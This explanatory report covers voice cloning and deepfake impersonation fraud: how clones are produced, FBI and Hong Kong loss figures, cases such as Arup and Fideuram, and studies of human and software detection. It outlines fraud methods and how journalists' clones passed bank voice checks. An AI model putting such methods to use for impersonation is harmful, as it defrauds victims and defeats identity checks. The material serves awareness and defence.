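# Voice cloning and deepfake impersonation fraud: cases, scale and countermeasures

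## How are voices and faces cloned for fraud, and how much money is lost?

Voice cloning and deepfake impersonation fraud is the use of synthetic speech, images or video to pose as a real person and obtain money, access or data. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a real person. The broader term "deepfake" covers audio, images or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The person impersonated may be a chief financial officer, a grandchild, a government official or a film star.

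Most of these schemes existed before cloning software. In business email compromise (BEC), someone posing as an executive, supplier or lawyer gets an organisation to send money; investigators use the term even when the contact is by phone or video. In a distress scam, or grandparent scam, a caller poses as a relative who needs money urgently for an emergency. Virtual kidnappers demand a ransom for someone who has not been abducted. Investment fraudsters use famous people's faces in advertisements, and other criminals present a forged face to a lender's online identity check. Cloning helps criminals pass as someone the victim, or the lender's software, recognises.

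### How a clone is made

The usual way to clone a voice starts with a speaker encoder, a program that reduces a short recording to a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The embedding describes the voice but not the words spoken. Developers train the encoder on many people's speech until two clips of the same person produce nearly the same embedding and clips of different people produce very different ones. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is closer to 1 when the voices are more alike.

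The rest of the system generates new speech to fit those numbers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an acoustic model combines the user's typed text with the embedding. The model typically produces a mel spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. A program called a vocoder then turns the chart into sound.

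Older systems joined fragments of a speaker's recordings, so every new voice required a large new database. A modern acoustic model has already been trained on a great deal of other people's speech, so the target's recording only needs to supply what distinguishes that voice, and a few seconds can now be enough. Models that minimise their average error drift towards the average speaker, as Sun and colleagues explain, so individual quirks can vanish from the clone. A noisy sample also makes a worse clone.

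Fraudsters use the technology in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the victim can talk back. Speech generated from typed text suits voicemail and voice messages because nobody expects an instant reply. In January 2025, a Hong Kong merchant buying cryptocurrency-mining equipment sent about HK$145 million in three transfers after receiving WhatsApp voice messages, apparently from the seller's financial manager. According to the Bangkok Post's *Hong Kongers lose B870m to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used*, police thought the fraudsters had probably taken over the manager's account and used AI to mimic the manager's voice.

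Live voice conversion changes the fraudster's speech into the target's voice as they talk, so they can hold a conversation. The software separates the words from the fraudster's timbre, then rebuilds the sound with the target's embedding. Delay is the main engineering problem, since the best-sounding converters have tended to be slow. Conversion also reproduces timbre better than accent, so the fraudster presumably still needs roughly the right accent.

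Live face swapping replaces a caller's face on video while the caller moves and talks. One Hong Kong syndicate used it to give its callers the faces of attractive women and took HK$360 million from men across the region, according to Lo's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*. *Containing Risks of Abusive or Malicious Deepfakes*, a guide from PolyU, a Hong Kong university, describes the related techniques of re-enactment, which copies one person's expressions onto another's face, and lip syncing, which fits a person's mouth movements to false audio.

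Fraudsters can avoid live processing by making a video beforehand from public clips and playing it in a meeting. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong attended a meeting of this kind for nearly thirty minutes, and a fake chief financial officer ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million. In an earlier case, police found that the fraudster had not interacted with the victim during the meeting, but had ended it on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by text message. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, describes both cases.

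### How much audio a clone needs

Microsoft researchers reported in January 2023 that their system, VALL-E, could imitate an unfamiliar voice from about three seconds of audio. They had trained it on some 60,000 hours of English speech. A compression program first converts the sample into a sequence of discrete codes. VALL-E then continues the sequence much as a text generator continues a passage, estimating the probability of each next code from the earlier codes, the text to be spoken and the sample. Microsoft published the method and some audio examples but did not release the model. Its researchers warned that people could misuse it to fool voice identification or impersonate a specific speaker.

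In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a system that could clone a voice from a single sample of about fifteen seconds. The company let a small group of partners use it but put off a general release, citing the potential for misuse and that year's elections. OpenAI also wanted institutions to adapt first, and urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

Neither decision kept voice cloning out of public hands. The start-up Coqui had already put its cloning model XTTS online in 2023, which needs a sample of about six seconds. Resemble AI's Chatterbox followed in 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS in January 2026, both free to download under licences that allow commercial use. Alibaba says its model can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Anyone with a suitable computer can run such a model at home without a company seeing the text or asking whose voice it is.

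Hong Kong's assistant privacy commissioner, 陳 (2026), said in a May 2026 public talk, *識破新世代騙案* (roughly, "seeing through a new generation of scams"), that cloning a voice or face takes a few seconds of audio or video and that non-experts can now do it cheaply. The Hong Kong Police Force reported in its *Cybersecurity Report 2025* that scammers can fabricate identity proofs and publicity material at virtually no cost.

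### What the FBI counted in 2025

The most detailed official source on losses is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints received and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The FBI did not record this category in 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't show a trend.

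| Type of fraud (AI-related complaints only) | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 |
| Confidence/romance, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |
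| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

The $893 million covers fraud with any reported AI element, including text, and the FBI gives no separate total for cloned voices or faces. Investment fraud makes up 71% of these losses, and cloning is hardest to isolate in this category. Some of these schemes use fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives, but the FBI also describes scammers who use AI to write thousands of slightly different chat conversations. Similarly, a BEC complaint may concern an email that a chatbot wrote in the style of a chief executive, and a romance complaint may concern an invented profile and a script.

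The FBI's closest figure for voice-cloning losses is for distress scams, which depend entirely on the voice. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, though the FBI's wording does not establish that every caller used a cloned voice. Financial losses are a poor measure of employment fraud, in which impostors use altered voices, and possibly deepfakes, in online job interviews. The FBI believes these impostors are generally after access to company networks rather than money.

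The BEC figure is somewhat doubtful because it comes from only 135 complaints, so a single large case could greatly change the annual total. The complaints average about $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for BEC in general, but their total of about $30 million is only 1% of all BEC losses. The engineering firm Arup lost about US$26 million in the single case reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), and one indictment, still unproved, concerns $129 million.

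The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That can make the total too low, because victims who never suspect a clone have no reason to mention one, and many victims never file a complaint. Investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI infers from this that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. The inference is weak, because the same gap between total and AI-related losses would appear if most investment fraud used no AI.

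The definition can also push the total up. A victim may blame AI for a convincing voice on the phone when a human mimic or a bad line would explain it just as well. The definition doesn't exclude fake investment platforms that merely advertised an "AI trading bot". Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the total, so such platforms could add a lot to it, but the FBI doesn't publish how often this happens.

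The detailed tables do not add up to the headline total either. Across all crime types, they come to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which is 8,868 complaints and almost $95 million short. The report's appendix does not explain the difference. Double counting cannot be the cause, because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type and double counting would make the tables' totals too large. Complaints without a crime type should not be the cause either, because, according to the appendix, analysts can add the AI label only after selecting a crime type. The tables for all internet crime have a similar gap, covering only 768,452 of 1,008,597 complaints, so the cause probably lies in how IC3 compiles its statistics generally.

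### What Hong Kong's police counted

Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023, so their figures are narrower than the FBI's and easier to check against actual cases. They had recorded three cases by 31 May 2024. Two were the video conferences of January and May 2024. In the third, a syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 in total. The Hong Kong Government published these cases in response to a question from a legislator, who had cited a study that reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. The study and the police could both be right if the study counted blocked attempts and the police counted reported crimes, though a tenfold rise from a very low base would still mean a small number of scams.

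In December 2024, the Hong Kong Government's reply *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies* again reported three cases, this time for January to November of that year. These included the HK$360 million romance syndicate, which police had broken up in October with 27 arrests. The two replies together cover four cases, because two were counted in both.

The merchant's HK$145 million loss was the largest from a single fraud in the first nine months of 2025, when the city recorded 32,142 frauds and HK$5.64 billion in losses (The Standard, 2025). In another deepfake case that year, the Hong Kong Police Force arrested 31 people in January over virtual-asset scams that used AI-generated images and deepfake videos and cost victims more than HK$34 million. Later in the year, it broke up two groups that forged identities with deepfakes. One group blended its members'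 features into the photographs on lost identity cards, then uploaded selfie footage to pass as the cardholders.

Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). Technology crime overall fell by 13.9% over the same months, so some real decline in deepfake scams is plausible. But a case is counted only if somebody realises that the voice or face was fake, and the count excludes some kinds of crime. Police do not break down blackmail cases by whether AI was involved, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content* (July 2026). The police figure is decent evidence that no company in the city reported another nine-figure loss to a deepfake video call, but much weaker evidence about small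 frauds that use cloned voices.

### Where the larger numbers come from

Figures from outside the police are much higher. In a talk, 陳 presented a worldwide tally of $2.19 billion in deepfake fraud since 2019, with $1.65 billion of it in 2025. Hong Kong's share was $229 million. The Hong Kong cases described above, from the loan syndicate to the identity forgers, total roughly HK$745 million, or about US$95 million. Some of the difference may be cases that police have not described publicly. But the tally is more than twice the traceable losses even in Hong Kong, where records are unusually good, so it is not a reliable guide to losses in countries with worse records.

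The most quoted forecast comes from the Deloitte Center for Financial Services, a research arm of the consulting firm. In 2024 it said generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, a growth rate of 32% a year. The forecast is often quoted as saying that AI fraud will cost $40 billion by 2027, but Deloitte's 2023 baseline cannot be a measure of deepfakes, because it nearly equals the $12.5 billion in losses the FBI recorded that year from internet crime of every kind. The forecast is about how fast reported online crime as a whole might grow with AI's help.

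Read that way, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year would take $12.3 billion to $21.4 billion in two years, and the FBI's total for 2025 was $20.9 billion. But less than $0.9 billion of that total was AI-related. People who quote the $40 billion as future losses to deepfakes are mostly counting ordinary fraud.

The claim that 77% of targets lose money comes from *The Artificial Imposter*, a 2023 report by McAfee, which sells security software. The report used an online survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said an AI voice scam had targeted them, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew, but nobody checked whether any of the voices were clones. Of the self-described victims, 77% said they had lost money. If that figure covers only people who said they were targeted themselves, it is based on roughly 700 answers.

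Taken literally, the survey's numbers imply that about 20 million Americans had lost money to a cloned voice by the spring of 2023. Under-reporting to the FBI is severe, but it would have to be extraordinary to reconcile that figure with the 22,364 AI-related complaints of all kinds in 2025. People who lost money were probably more likely to answer yes to the survey, because they had a reason to remember a strange call and look for a cause, while someone who hung up after ten seconds may never have wondered whether the voice was synthetic. The people who hung up are missing from the denominator, so the 77% cannot serve as the chance that a person who receives such a call will pay.

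## What happened in the best-documented cases?

Companies have suffered the largest known losses. They keep bank records and usually call the police, so the theft is rarely in doubt. It can be much less certain that the voice was cloned, and in some cases that conclusion depends on what one person remembers hearing.

### The first reported clones, 2019 and 2020

In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The fraudsters rang back to say the parent had reimbursed the money, then rang a third time to ask for another payment. No reimbursement had arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so he didn't pay again. The first payment was moved from Hungary to Mexico and other places.

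The public account comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whom the Wall Street Journal interviewed for *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The insurer would not name the companies, and the police investigation ended without a suspect. Euler Hermes paid the claim in full, so the loss is fairly well established. The evidence that the caller used AI is weaker. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and Kirsch tried commercial software on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. So a clone was possible in 2019, but a good mimic could have made the same call, and Kirsch did not describe a recording that could settle the question.

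The second case involved far more money. On 15 January 2020, a branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the company's director. The caller said the company was about to acquire another business and that a lawyer would coordinate the deal. The manager then received emails from the "director" and the "lawyer", including a letter authorising the lawyer to act, and sent $35 million to several accounts on the lawyer's instructions.

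These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner’s Appointment* (2021), which asked a court to help Dubai prosecutors obtain American bank records. Emirati investigators had counted at least 17 defendants and traced about $416,000 to two accounts in the United States. The application does not mention any recovered money.

The manager worked in Hong Kong for a Japanese company, according to the current text of Forbes' *Fraudsters Cloned Company Director’s Voice In $35 Million Bank Heist, Police Find* (2021). Forbes updated the story in May 2023, after the Emirati foreign ministry pointed out that the victim was a Japanese business. Some accounts place the victim in the United Arab Emirates, presumably because Dubai's prosecutors led the investigation and the court filing gives no location.

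The filing attributes the claim that "deep voice" technology was used to the Emirati investigation. An official finding is stronger evidence than an insurer's opinion, but the American lawyers were only passing it on and did not explain how the investigators reached it. The deception also relied on the emails and the letter, not just the voice.

Fraudsters had already used much the same script without voice cloning. In 2018, impostors held conference calls with the Indian arm of the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, posing as the group's chief executive and a Swiss lawyer to discuss a supposed secret acquisition. They took about $18.6 million, and reports described people acting the parts. A large loss and a convincing voice are not enough to show that a caller used AI.

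### Arup, January 2024

The evidence that AI was used is strongest in the case of Arup, a London-based engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference with what appeared to be the finance chief and other staff, all of whom were fake. They looked and sounded like colleagues, which overcame the employee's doubts, according to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

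In the Arup case, the fraudsters made the deepfake video beforehand from YouTube clips of the executives rather than generating it live, a police superintendent told reporters, according to an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press. They sent the payment instructions afterwards by instant message, so the fake finance chief only had to be convincing for the length of the video and never had to answer a question.

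The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office in Britain, and the police received a report on 29 January.

Arup did not identify itself as the victim until May. "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used," a spokesperson told Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*. The company added that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The police had separately concluded that the video was fake, so the evidence that AI was used does not rest on the employee's memory alone. Neither Arup nor the police mentioned recovering any money in their statements that year. The police investigation was still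 open in late June, according to the Hong Kong Government.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender claimed that Intesa urgently needed transfers for a deal abroad and that, for technical reasons, they had to go through Fideuram's treasury.

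Molesini then took a call from a man who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the head of a large law firm's Italian practice. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised the voice. Emails faked to look like they came from the firm gave the details of the foreign companies and accounts, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The finance director made the payments on the chairman's instructions. About €95 million left the bank, mostly for China and Hong Kong, before Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm.

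Two sources told Reuters that the bank had recovered roughly €53 million and that some €36 million was still missing (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). Those sums leave about €6 million of the €95 million fraud unexplained. Zazoom's *Truffa da 95mln di € a Fideuram tramite finto Whatsapp Ai* (2026) gives €59 million recovered, which equals €95 million minus the missing €36 million.

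The gap probably comes from rounding. A bank in China blocked and returned "more than" €40 million, and a court froze another €13 million in Portugal, which add up to the €53 million Reuters reported. The Italian reports say "at least" €36 million is missing, so the true shortfall is probably between €36 million and €42 million. The fraudsters had converted at least €36 million into cryptocurrency, and Italian prosecutors are still pursuing it through requests to other countries.

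Prosecutors in Milan have put one foreign national under investigation, but the name may be false, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Molesini is not under investigation. He resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

The reports all say the lawyer's voice on the call was a clone, but most of them trace back to Corriere della Sera, and Reuters' sources were anonymous. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment, and nobody has published a technical analysis of the call. Still, Molesini knew the real lawyer, who had nothing to do with the affair, so the impostor had to imitate a particular voice closely. That makes a clone more likely than if the lawyer had been a stranger.

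### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment describing a similar method on a much larger scale. They accuse three men of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world between July 2024 and February 2026. The charges are unproven. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September, and all three are awaiting extradition.

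The alleged scheme began with an email to an employee, often in accounts, from someone posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which the group used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, for instructions on the wire transfer. Prosecutors quoted in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) said one defendant had a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". After the transfer, the group allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency.

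The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) lists losses for six of them, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These losses add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. One attempt failed in October 2024, when the operations department of a New York investment firm stopped a $2.85 million payment at the last moment, after an employee had authorised it, according to Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026).

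It is hard to tell from the public material how much of this depended on AI. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's press release refers to "super intelligence" but does not name any tools. If the employee had never spoken to the lawyer, a confident speaker with a script might have been enough for that part. The employee may well have known the executive's voice, so that impersonation is more likely to have needed AI. A trial could bring out recordings or software, which would make this the best-documented case.

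### Calls to families

In a distress scam, the "relative" typically cries that they have had an accident or are under arrest, then hands the phone to a "lawyer" or "police officer" who asks for bail money. In July 2025, a woman in Dover, Florida, handed over $15,000 in cash after hearing what she was sure was her daughter's voice on the phone. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car, and a supposed lawyer explained how to pay. The cloned part of such a call, if there is one, may last only a few seconds.

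In a virtual kidnapping, the caller pretends to have abducted someone and demands a ransom. The best-known account is Jennifer DeStefano's testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee in June 2023. DeStefano, who lived in Arizona, said she answered a call from an unknown number that January and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter Briana, sobbing that she had "messed up". A man then threatened to drug the girl and leave her in Mexico. He demanded $1 million, then lowered this to $50,000 in cash, which DeStefano was to bring with her when his associates picked her up in a van.

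DeStefano was at a dance studio with her younger daughter, and other mothers there called the emergency services and DeStefano's husband, who found Briana safe. DeStefano paid nothing. She testified that she had never doubted the voice. The emergency dispatcher, who knew of similar scams, suggested that it was AI. DeStefano said that when she tried to report the call, the police treated it as a prank because nobody had been kidnapped and no money had changed hands.

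In May 2026 a man told Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played a voice crying "I'm so scared". According to Arshad, the caller kept Del Mastro on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. Del Mastro couldn't find her there, so she called her daughter, who had been at work all day. Police are investigating, but Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back.

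Both women were certain they recognized the voice, and both may have heard a clone. But people rarely record such calls, so investigators usually have nothing to test. A parent's recognition is weak evidence here, because sobbing hides much of what makes a voice distinctive and a terrified listener does not compare it carefully. Virtual kidnappers deceived parents for years without cloning. The FBI described calls in 2017 that opened with a woman screaming for help. Some parents then blurted out their child's name, which the caller could use to continue the scam.

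In December 2025, the FBI warned that virtual kidnappers were altering pictures from social media and sending them as "proof of life". Comparing them with genuine photographs may reveal a missing tattoo or scar, or the wrong body proportions. The criminals sometimes send the pictures in disappearing messages, which leaves the family little time to look closely. The FBI did not say in its notice how many families had received such pictures or how much they had paid.

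### Officials as bait

People who impersonate officials often want something other than money, at least at first. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors built rapport, then sent a link that was supposedly for moving the conversation to another messaging app but could give them access to the target's accounts. They could then use the contacts in one account to approach the next target. In a second notice that December, the FBI dated the activity back to 2023 and added that the impostors had also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances.

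In one of two cases that became public that year, someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, contacted senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like Wiles's, and officials suspected the impersonator had used AI. The impersonator asked for a list of people the president might pardon and, in another request, for a cash transfer. Reports at the time did not identify anyone who had paid.

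In June, an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department concluded in an internal cable that AI had produced the messages, and officials said the attempts had failed. Analysts can examine a recorded voicemail, so the conclusion that AI was used is firmer here than in most cases involving live calls, though the department did not publish its analysis.

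In Italy that February, callers posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or as members of his staff asked some of the country's richest people to help pay for the release of fictitious hostages in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, and the authorities later recovered almost all of it.

Reuters reported that the fraudsters used AI to mimic the minister's voice. il Giornale, however, mentions only a "false" Crosetto and describes the cloned voice at Fideuram as an advance on earlier frauds, including the one against Moratti. Either version is plausible, because an almost identical scheme had worked a decade before. From 2015, a gang posed as the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. One member wore a silicone mask on video calls, and the gang took more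 than €50 million.

Criminals also imitate local officials. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in October 2026 that sounded like Steve Moser of the sheriff's office. The sheriff's office is confident that the voice was a clone. Callers in this type of scam claim that the victim has missed jury duty or faces arrest. Reports of similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania that month said that some callers sounded like local officers but did not explicitly mention cloning.

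### Celebrities, partners and job applicants

A celebrity advertisement only has to attract a victim, because salespeople can then keep persuading that person for weeks. In 2023, Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old American retiree, saw a video in which Elon Musk seemed to endorse an investment. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the fraudsters had taken a genuine interview and replaced the voice with a clone. Beauchamp began with $248, eventually put in more than $690,000, most of his retirement savings, and lost it. The alteration is easy to establish because the original footage exists, but it is harder to say how much of the loss to attribute to the video, since Beauchamp paid nearly all of the money after the first contact.

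Many such clips may never lead to a loss. Hong Kong police knew of 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024, and had no report of anyone losing money as a direct result, according to the Hong Kong Government. However, a victim who spent weeks talking to a fake broker might not tell police about the video that started it.

In romance scams, scammers have to sustain the impersonation for much longer. A Frenchwoman known publicly as Anne lost about €830,000 to someone who posed as Brad Pitt for more than a year. The first message, in early 2023, came from an account in the name of Pitt's mother. The scammer later asked for money to cover customs charges on gifts, then for cancer treatment, and sent fake pictures of Pitt in a hospital bed, which press reports described as AI-generated. The pictures look crude to an outsider, but Anne saw them after months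 of affectionate messages. The Hong Kong syndicate that took HK$360 million used more advanced technology that let its members swap their faces during live video calls.

False job candidates usually want a salary, access to the employer's network, or both. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean operative using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 sent the new employee a work laptop, and the operative began loading malware onto it almost at once. Security staff noticed and cut off the machine within about half an hour, and the company reported no loss of data.

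KnowBe4 could use the story to promote its business, but the story also embarrassed the company, which makes it more believable. AI played a small part in the deception. The applicant used it to alter a stock photograph for the application, and the interviewers saw a real person who looked enough like the altered photograph to pass.

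## Can people or software tell a clone from a real person?

A victim's certainty that they recognized a voice does not show that the caller used a clone. Researchers can instead play known clones to listeners and count how many of the clones they mistake for real voices.

### What listeners hear

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices might be synthetic, and asked whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. They almost always gave that answer for two real clips of one speaker and rarely gave it for clips of two people with similar voices.

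Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and labelled it real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a later test, put the share of clones that pass lower, at 59%. It collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 celebrities. But listeners matched two genuine recordings of the same celebrity only 69% of the time, just ten percentage points more often than they accepted a clone. The genuine clips came from different interviews and podcasts, and people can sound quite different from one recording to the next. This variation helps fraudsters, because an employee who thinks the boss sounds slightly off can blame a cold or a bad line.

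People's accuracy at spotting synthetic speech varies a lot between studies. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed twelve papers and found that many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. Some results were much lower. In one study, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases, so familiarity may not be much protection.

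Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that 172 young adults classified only 54% of voices correctly, compared with 65% of faces. Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they were right about a voice. The low score may be partly due to the clips, which came from Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from both real and cloned recordings, and their own listeners also had difficulty telling the two apart.

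The evidence also casts doubt on the advice to listen for breathing. Ivory's participants did slightly better if they said they had relied on it, but Lavan's team had already removed the breaths from the recordings. The analysis covered eight cues, so this result is probably due to chance. In Barrington's study, the least accurate listeners relied on breathing as much as on any other cue.

People seem better at telling clones from real voices when the speech is longer and unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for clips of someone reading aloud and 77% for unscripted answers. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. However, their clones were all generated from typed transcripts. A fraudster using live voice conversion would supply real hesitations and a natural rhythm, so unscripted speech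 might help less.

### Scam scripts and distraction

The experiment closest to a scam call is very small. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 clips to 22 Americans. Each clip was the first 10 to 15 seconds of a bank, tax, lottery or prize scam. Human speakers recorded half of the clips, and a speech generator produced the rest from the same scripts. Participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly.

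Bhatti and colleagues conclude that this was worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and guessed at the rest would score 37.5% on average.

A better measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell AI clips from human ones from a habit of giving one answer. Here it equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of AI clips that people call AI, F is the share of human clips they call AI, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who cannot tell the difference has a d′ of zero. Bhatti's participants scored about zero and Ivory's scored 0.20 for voices, while Barrington's average scores give a d′ of about 0.7.

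The scam-call listeners could barely tell AI voices from human ones, but the study used only two human speakers and two stock AI voices, neither of which imitated a particular person. The nine participants with cybersecurity training got 9.6 clips wrong on average, barely fewer than the overall average of 10.

Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes cloned voices harder to detect. Thirty volunteers listened to genuine clips of four newsreaders, then judged whether further clips were real or cloned. For half of these, they also had to watch changing digits on a screen and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They scored 68% without the extra task and 66% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

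The volunteers scored 75% on clips that accompanied news footage. They heard only eight clips and always did this part last, so practice could have contributed, although the researchers found no significant sign of it. Only 11 of the 30 found the double task harder than listening alone, so the experiment does not show that distraction is harmless.

None of these tasks puts people under the pressure of a call in which their daughter seems to be sobbing. Participants usually know that some of the voices are fake, and often half are. People outside a laboratory tend to assume that a voice is genuine until something makes them suspicious, so Ivory and colleagues warn that experiments may overstate how well they would detect fakes. The victim of a distress scam may also hear only a few seconds of the voice. However, the victim can ask the caller questions, which a participant listening to a recording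 can't do.

People also miss many deepfakes on video. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 70 ten-second videos of strangers to 1,901 students, who recognised 75% of the real videos but only 50% of the deepfakes. The deepfakes came from an older collection, so the results may understate how hard current ones are to detect. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults identified 72% of deepfakes of public figures, but were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos. Video can also make viewers less wary, as it did for the Arup employee who had at first suspected phishing.

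### Voices as passwords

Speaker verification software typically compares an embedding of the caller's speech with one from a stored sample, and accepts the caller if the two are close enough. Cloning programs generate speech to fit a similar embedding of the victim's voice. Tang and Groh argue that verification software would probably accept some clones that people hear as a different person.

In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that he had used a clone of his own voice to pass the voice check at Lloyds Bank, after several failed attempts, and could then see his balance and recent transactions. The next month, Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia used a clone of his own voice to get into his account with Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare payments service. Both men also had to supply another identifying detail. Their tests proved that a clone can pass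 a voice check, but not how often one would, because they involved only two people, each trying his own account.

Lloyds said at the time that it was confident in its system, and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, said it kept looking for threats and improving its security. In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large financial firms asking what they were doing about the risk.

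Some banks were still relying on voice checks in late 2024. That November, the BBC journalist Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks at Santander and Halifax. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers. Banks that keep voice checks can reduce the risk by treating a match as one sign among several, such as the customer's device and usual behaviour, and by running software that looks for synthetic speech on the call.

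### How detectors are trained and scored

Developers train a detector on thousands of recordings labelled as genuine or synthetic. The detector learns which features distinguish the two groups, then scores each new recording. Many recent detectors start from a large speech model that has already learned the patterns of human speech from unlabelled audio. Sun and colleagues describe some traces a detector might pick up, such as a rare word spoken in the wrong accent or a failure to reproduce how a speaker draws out the end of a phrase.

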